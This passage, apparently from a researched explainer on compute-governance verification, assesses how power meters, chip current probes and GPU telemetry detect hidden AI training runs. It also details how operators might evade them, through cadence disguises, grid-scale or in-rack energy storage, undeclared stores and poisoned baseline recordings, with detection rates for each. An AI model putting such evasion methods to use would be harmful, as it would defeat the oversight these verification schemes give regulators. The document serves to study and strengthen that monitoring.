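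The overhead for a frontier developer is hard to estimate because its models have thousands of times as many parameters as those tested. The formula predicted an overhead of 163% for the form with the higher overhead, well below the measured 267%, and gives 53% to 184% for other plausible values of *B*ₙₒᵢₛₑ. The researchers also searched only a limited set of schedules, so a disguise with less overhead may exist. If the 93% overhead held at frontier scale, a run that normally takes 90 days would take 174 days on the same hardware.

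A better search of the spectrogram would recover only part of what the disguise hides. Adding up the evidence from all possible paths, instead of using only the best one, raised detection from 45% to 61% of windows for the costlier form of the disguise and from 28% to 36% for the stronger one.

### Adding up a day of evidence

A verifier can't accuse an operator based on one window. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest site would set off the detector about three times a day.

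A run's chances of staying hidden are also correlated from one window to the next, because a simulated run keeps the same normal cadence and the same background jobs all day, and some cadences are easier to hide than others. The 73% is an average over runs that the tracker detects often and runs that it hardly ever detects. Treating it as an independent chance in each window would give a run only a 2% chance of getting through an hour unnoticed, which is too low.

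The researchers therefore combine the windows with a test that a verifier can stop at any time. For each window, the test finds *p*, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated honest windows that scored at least as high, and converts it into

$$e=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}.$$

The test multiplies the windows' *e* values together through the day and flags a training run once the product exceeds 1,000. A window that only 1% of honest windows would match multiplies the product by 5, so five in a row are enough to flag a run. A typical honest window shrinks the product by about 18%. Because *e* averages 1 over all honest windows, Ville's inequality keeps the chance of ever flagging an honest site below 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. This guarantee assumes that honest windows are independent of one another. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms.

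The test flagged 68% of runs that used the costlier disguise within an hour, 95% within three hours and all of them within six. With the stronger disguise, it flagged 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

Watching for longer would probably not catch most of the remaining 13%, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs, high-scoring windows were so rare that the product shrank more than it grew. The researchers also drew each run's cadence at random and tested each disguise on its own, so an operator who combined disguises might escape more than 13% of the time.

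### Ordinary loads that look like training

The tracker detects a regular schedule, whatever computation causes it. To see how much this matters, Kimpson and colleagues tested three classifiers that use more features of the power profile. All three separated training from inference perfectly when the two ran separately. But they also flagged as training at least 97% of windows from each of five simulated loads that do not train a model. The five loads included a periodic program unrelated to AI, a power controller switching on and off, and inference requests that arrive in regular bursts.

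Any detector will flag two loads with the same power profile equally often, even with more data or a better classifier. An alarm is therefore a better reason to inspect a facility than to accuse its operator.

Real equipment produces such power cycles near 0.4 Hz, inside the search range. The researchers measured one at 0.31–0.45 Hz in the power management of a single NVIDIA A100 GPU. Cheerla reports that Dominion's year-long grid record showed a data-centre workload cycling at about 0.40 Hz, which engineers first mistook for a stability problem. Steady inference can also produce a regular cycle. Wang and colleagues found that newer GPUs finish each batch of requests sooner, which shortens the cycle and could bring it into the search range.

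The regular power swing from each GPU's own power controller probably matters least at a large site. Controllers on separate chips aren't synchronized, so with 50,000 GPUs their combined swing would be about 220 times smaller relative to the training swing than it is on one GPU.

A verifier could keep a list of harmless rhythms at each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, and ignore alarms at those frequencies. Compiling the list would require access to the hardware, and an operator who knew the list could try to hide a run at one of the listed frequencies.

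At a site that may legally train small models, the tracker may find a permitted run but can't show how large it is, because its score measures contrast rather than size. Total energy use isn't enough to determine the size either. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculated from A100 measurements that, in the worst case, a power record can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity for the declared kind of arithmetic. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format.

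### How far the simulation can be trusted

There is good evidence that power swings from real training reach the meter. Choukse and colleagues describe them as visible at the level of racks, data centres and the grid. The detection rates are much less certain. Ko and Zhu took their parameters from published measurements, but they could compare their simulated profiles with real ones only qualitatively, because data from whole facilities is not public. Measurements from a single GPU are a poor substitute for that data. On one A100, the cadence changed the board's power by only about 0.4%, because a lone GPU never waits for others.

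The inference model has weaker support, since nobody has checked it against recorded power. Its decoding noise has a typical size of 80% of the average serving power, whereas total variability was only 13% of the average at the 240-server site that Wilkins and colleagues simulated from measured server behaviour. The power used for real inference at a large site therefore probably varies much less than it does in the model.

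Quieter inference could help or hurt detection. It looks less like training, but it would no longer hide the small training and fine-tuning jobs that run in the background. Since the score ignores absolute size, the tracker might flag an honest site for those jobs alone. A verifier would have to set the threshold using readings taken at the site when the verifier knows no large training run is under way. It may struggle to get such readings from an operator it doesn't trust.

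The search range also leaves out slower training. It covers iterations of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, while *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* assumes one to ten seconds. *EasyRider* bases its trace on the published readings from Choukse and colleagues' production job. The largest dips in that trace come about 22 seconds apart, so a 16-second frame is too short to contain a full cycle.

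A verifier could search for lower frequencies by using longer frames. Each frame would have to last nearly two minutes to hold as many 22-second cycles as a current frame holds at the lowest frequency the tracker covers. Five minutes of readings would contain only four overlapping frames, so the verifier would need to analyse much longer stretches at a time. That is feasible for a run that lasts weeks, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test it.

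They also left out training that has no regular cadence. In asynchronous training, the GPUs don't all wait for one another, so their power draw need not rise and fall together. Reinforcement learning may be the bigger omission, because most of its energy goes into work that looks like inference at the meter.

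## Whether storage defeats a power meter

Kimpson and colleagues' detector finds most disguised training runs at a facility meter, but they did not test it against an operator with a large energy store. Kimpson and colleagues accept that a store big enough to flatten the load entirely would erase anything a passive meter could pick up. The argument that storage defeats metering has three steps:

1. A store that flattens the iteration cadence is small and doesn't slow training.
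2. Grid requirements are leading operators to install such stores anyway, so a flat load is no sign of concealment.
3. The verifier reads only the facility meter.

If all three hold, and the operator also matches the average power of the declared workload, the verifier can't detect the hidden run by metering.

### The best case for each step

At the illustrative 100 MW site, an ideal 1.9 kWh store would remove a 30 MW swing that repeats every second, and the chips would still run at full speed. The strongest disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found without storage requires 93% more computation. If the site's hardware costs $2 billion and lasts five years, that disguise wastes about $190 million of hardware a year. Storage wear would cost about $2.4 million a year, even at the highest rate assumed in the storage simulations.

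The operator could also use a few more kilowatt-hours of storage to add random fluctuations of a few megawatts. These would hide some of the remaining ripple and look more like inference than a perfectly flat line would.

Grid engineers also want to suppress the frequencies that a verifier looks for. The detector searches between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. According to Choukse and colleagues, long transmission lines can resonate below about 1 Hz, neighbouring generators between roughly 1 and 2.5 Hz, and turbine shafts from about 7 Hz upwards. They give an example of a utility limit that covers oscillations from 0.1 to 20 Hz. Utilities also limit how fast a site's demand changes, and may penalise a site or cut its supply if it strays too far from its planned use.

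According to the American Public Power Association, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, says that large loads have already caused oscillations. NERC's May 2026 guideline, *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads*, warns that if a site's load changes after the utility has studied it, the site may need equipment such as energy storage, and the utility may have to delay the connection or restrict the load until that equipment is in place. You et al. summarise its advice on AI training as smoothing the power with software, GPU settings or storage in the racks, and setting connection rules that limit the size of swings at each frequency.

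The guideline isn't binding, but Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes it as a bridge to standards that NERC planned to file with the federal regulator by the end of 2026. CAISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements* (2026), a proposal from California's grid operator, includes ramp-rate limits for large loads such as AI-training data centres. ESIG's *Large Load Performance Requirements*, a survey by the Energy Systems Integration Group, finds that grid operators and regulators are increasingly writing such rules.

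A verifier may also have only a facility meter, because operators will resist anything closer to the computers. Kimpson and colleagues expect realistic agreements to rarely allow fine-grained access to the GPUs. Once storage has removed the cadence, the facility meter still measures total energy. That total bounds the amount of computation only weakly because the operator, as Kimpson and colleagues point out, controls much of what determines the energy used per operation.

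### How flat the reading has to be

Kimpson and colleagues tested partial smoothing by placing a simulated filter between the computers and the meter to suppress swings around one frequency. The operator made no other attempt to hide the run.

| Centre of the filter | Runs detected with half the swing removed | Runs detected with 90–100% removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 Hz | At least 98% | At least 98% |
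| 0.8 Hz | At least 98% | 80–86% |
| 1.0–1.2 Hz | At least 98% | 45–63% |

Removing half the swing barely matters because the detector measures contrast on a logarithmic scale. If the filter removes a share *r* of the swing and the background stays the same, the contrast falls by

$$-2\ln(1-r).$$

That is 1.4 when half the swing is removed and 4.6 when 90% is. The detector needs an average score of only about 0.91, so an undisguised run can lose some contrast and still trigger an alarm.

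A well-tuned store could hide more than the results for deep filters suggest. The simulated runs had cadences from 0.5 to 1.5 Hz, but the filter stayed at one frequency. A filter centred at 1 Hz lets roughly half of a 0.7 Hz swing through, so the filter probably mostly missed many of the runs that were detected. An operator knows its own cadence and could adjust the store as the cadence drifts.

The filter was also better than real equipment because it used power readings from after each moment as well as before it, which no controller can do in real time. Storage that responds 10 milliseconds late leaves 6% of a one-second swing uncancelled, or about 1.9 MW at the illustrative site. That ripple would be well above the simulated meter's noise, which was about 0.5% of its average reading and would be 0.45 MW at this site.

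Shrinking every fast fluctuation by the same factor doesn't help the operator much, because the detector compares each frequency with the others. In the simulation, the background in a training run's spectrum was about a thousand times as strong as the meter noise. A store would have to shrink every fluctuation by about 97% to bring the background down to the noise level, and even then the cadence would probably still stand out. An operator might therefore do better to add random fluctuations than to keep flattening the load.

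Wear is also a problem, because a 90-day run with one iteration a second charges and discharges the storage 7.8 million times. If 5% of the storage units failed and the others couldn't make up for them, the meter would again register 1.5 MW of the swing until somebody repaired the failed units.

No one has published a test of the detector on the output of a storage system, real or simulated, so the first step of the argument is plausible but unproven. Fast storage tuned to a particular job could probably hide that job from a facility meter, but storage installed and tuned only to satisfy a utility may well leave enough ripple to detect.

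### What the grid rules ask for

A utility's limit on power variation, such as the 10 MW in Choukse and colleagues' example, is much looser than the limit needed to hide a workload. Grid requirements also depend on location. NERC is particularly concerned about fluctuations between 5 and 60 Hz near large turbine generators. Equipment that an operator buys to smooth those fluctuations could leave a one-second cadence almost unchanged.

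A site that runs only inference has little need for equipment that smooths the regular power swings of training, but it may still have it. Some racks come with capacitors in their power supplies, and an operator may have designed the building for training before changing its plans. ESIG (2026) treats rapid and cyclical changes in power demand as a general issue for large loads, so a utility could require smoothing without asking what the computers do.

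A flat reading is therefore weak evidence of concealment. But an operator that says it needs storage for the grid can't easily object to declaring it. NERC recommends that owners tell planners their ramp rates, on-site generation, storage and computing cycles, and that planners check their assumptions against load tests or validated technical documents. In May 2026 it also issued an alert with a questionnaire about data centres, with answers due by 3 August, according to MRO's *Large loads continue to reshape power grid planning and operations* (2026).

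A verifier who could see these documents could compare them with what the operator declared under an AI agreement. An operator that told its utility to expect training but told the verifier to expect inference would have to explain the discrepancy. Utilities also have reasons to care what a site is running. NERC cites experts in Texas who say that some sites switched from a data centre to cryptocurrency mining after the grid operator had approved their connection, and it recommends rules for when such a change should trigger a new study.

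The documents can't show how an operator has set its equipment on a given day. The same battery can leave a 10 MW ripple or a much smaller one, depending on its control software. The verifier therefore has to measure what the storage is doing.

### Moving the meter

The third step is the weakest, because the placement of the meters is open to negotiation. Kimpson and colleagues propose putting a meter between the storage and the computers, or on the storage itself.

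The energy balance shows why a meter on the store works. With no dummy load or on-site generation, a verifier who measures both the facility reading *u* and the store's charging power *b* can calculate the computers' load:

$$d(t)=u(t)-b(t).$$

If the store holds *u* constant, *b* has to offset every change in *d*. At the illustrative site, the store discharges at 10.5 MW for 0.65 seconds, then charges at 19.5 MW for 0.35 seconds. The full 30 MW swing disappears from the facility meter but appears on the store's own cable, where the verifier can run the same detector. Running the detector there doesn't require the two meters to have synchronised clocks, although the subtraction does.

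The operator's best response is to add a second, undeclared store. The declared store could then sit idle while the hidden one flattened the load, and neither meter would show anything unusual. A site battery with enough power would be hard to hide from an inspector, but storage inside racks would be easier to overlook. A meter between the store and the computers avoids this problem, as long as no other store is hidden downstream of it.

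If the racks contain storage, the meters therefore have to be closer to the chips. The table shows roughly how many meters the illustrative site would need, assuming 50,000 GPUs in racks of 72.

| Position of the meter | Storage that can still hide the load | Number of meters |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming cable | Any storage on the site | One or a few |
| Cable to each declared store | Undeclared storage | One per store |
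| Cable to each rack | Storage inside the rack | About 700 |
| Power supply to each GPU | Only small components on the GPU board | Up to 50,000 |

The capacitors in a GB300 NVL72's power supplies partly smooth even the reading on the rack's cable, but they can't remove a deep one-second swing. A meter there might still be close enough to the load to detect one.

The verifier can put probes on a random sample of GPUs instead of on every one. If a hidden run uses a tenth of the chips, 44 probes give a 99% chance that at least one is on a chip in the run. For a run that uses one chip in a hundred, the same chance would take about 460 probes. But sampling works only if the operator can't steer the hidden run away from the chips with probes, so the verifier would have to conceal the probes, move them often or control which chips get which jobs.

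Operators may soon have many fast meters of their own. Choukse and colleagues recommend monitoring power continuously across the data centre so that software can react to dangerous oscillations. A verifier couldn't trust readings that the operator controls, but the recommendation suggests that adding meters at these points is practical.

### Sensors beside the chip

Storage upstream of a chip has little effect on the readings of a sensor inside the chip or on its power cable. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples of training, inference and unrelated computation, using 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Their classifier identified the type of work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

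The clearest sign of training was a brief, distinctive drop in power when the GPU updated the model's parameters. Power drops because this step mostly moves data through memory. A single GPU produces this drop, so the sensor doesn't depend on thousands of chips pausing together.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training in four ways. The classifier detected three of them at least 99% of the time, even when it had no examples of that disguise. The hardest to detect used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and hid the short updates between long stretches of inference. The classifier detected this one between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule that flags the drop in power raised detection to at least 98%.

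All four disguises slowed training, by 28% to 69%, so a job would take between 1.4 and 3.3 times as long. Energy storage hides the job's cadence from a facility meter without slowing it. If the sensor is on the chip instead, storage no longer works and the operator is left with disguises that slow the job.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari instead used once-a-second readings of nine measures that NVIDIA GPUs already report, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on nine types of GPU. It caught at least 99.6% of training in each of four disguises that spread the work over several GPUs. Against the hardest disguises, whose designers had studied an earlier version of the classifier, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

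The operator controls the hardware and software that produce these readings, and could replace them with readings from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari say that the method therefore needs tamper-resistant measurements, signed data and protected monitoring software. The classifier also raises too many false alarms for anyone to act on a single one. It labelled about 3% of the half-minute windows that contained no training as training. At a site with 50,000 GPUs, that would be about 1,500 false alarms every half-minute.

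### Comparing the chip with its declared work

A verifier does not need to know what training looks like if it checks only whether a chip is doing what the operator declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with 23.4 hours of current recordings from one H200. The declared work was idling and two phases of inference, prefill and decode. A program learned what that work looks like in five-second windows, without any examples of training. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that only 5% of windows from separate recordings of decode and idling exceeded it.

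The program raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unfamiliar. During a day of tests, Kimpson hid bursts of training lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes inside declared inference. The program detected all 188 bursts that counted, with a median delay of 3 seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already active when the burst began, which slightly weakens the result. In other recordings, the program flagged at least 99.9% of training windows under five kinds of disguise.

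One false alarm occurred in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 44 probes would together raise about five false alarms an hour. The estimate is rough because less than half an hour of the 8.8 was inference and the rest was idling.

This method depends on honest recordings of the declared work. If the verifier forgets to record one type of work, the program raises constant alarms whenever that work runs, so the mistake is obvious. A program that had only decode recordings raised alarms for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

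The more serious failure, which would give the verifier no warning, could occur if the operator ran some training while the verifier was making the recordings. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the threshold, equivalent to about a minute and a half of training in half an hour. This raised the threshold so much that the program missed all of the best-disguised training, and it still raised no extra alarms on declared work.

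Kimpson recommends testing the program with disguised training that closely resembles the declared work. The program would have passed a test that used ordinary training, because it still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training. The verifier also has to make sure that nobody can train while it records the sessions the program learns from. It should record on several days, because the program flagged 29% of decode as unfamiliar after learning from a single session on another day.

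An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The cause could be training, an unrelated program or an honest mistake in the declaration, so the verifier would have to investigate. The operator in these tests didn't adapt its disguises to the program, and the tests covered one small model on one GPU. A commercial site might serve dozens of models, and each would need its own recordings.

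### Intrusion and secrecy

Power metering has an advantage over chip logs and staff interviews because the verifier can own the meter. A hidden run also has to draw power, so it always leaves some physical trace, even if storage moves the trace from one cable to another.

Meters placed closer to the hardware are more intrusive. A probe on a GPU's power cable requires access to the server, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect the regulator would probably need to monitor it on site continuously. Inspectors would also have to protect the probe from tampering, and the agreement would need rules for the probe itself. A government might accept a meter at the fence but refuse to let another country's inspectors open its servers.

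Fast measurements can also reveal confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover the structure and parameters of neural networks, and others that reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a model handled each token. A probe that can distinguish training from inference might therefore give a rival valuable information about the model or expose its users. Readings from a slow facility meter are much less sensitive.

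The verifier can reduce this risk by collecting less data. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled ten million times a second, but using only one reading in 256 hardly affected their results. Rahman and Tajdari needed only one reading a second from their nine counters, and those readings do not include the model's parameters or data. A sealed device next to the chip could also analyse the current and report only alarms. The operator would have to trust that the device sends nothing else, and the verifier that nobody had altered it.

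A less intrusive arrangement would meter the incoming cable and every declared store continuously, and use chip probes only for short, random checks. The operator could then pause a hidden run whenever inspectors arrived and switch the chips to the declared work. But unless the operator also had undeclared storage, the meters on the stores would show the training cadence stopping just before each visit.
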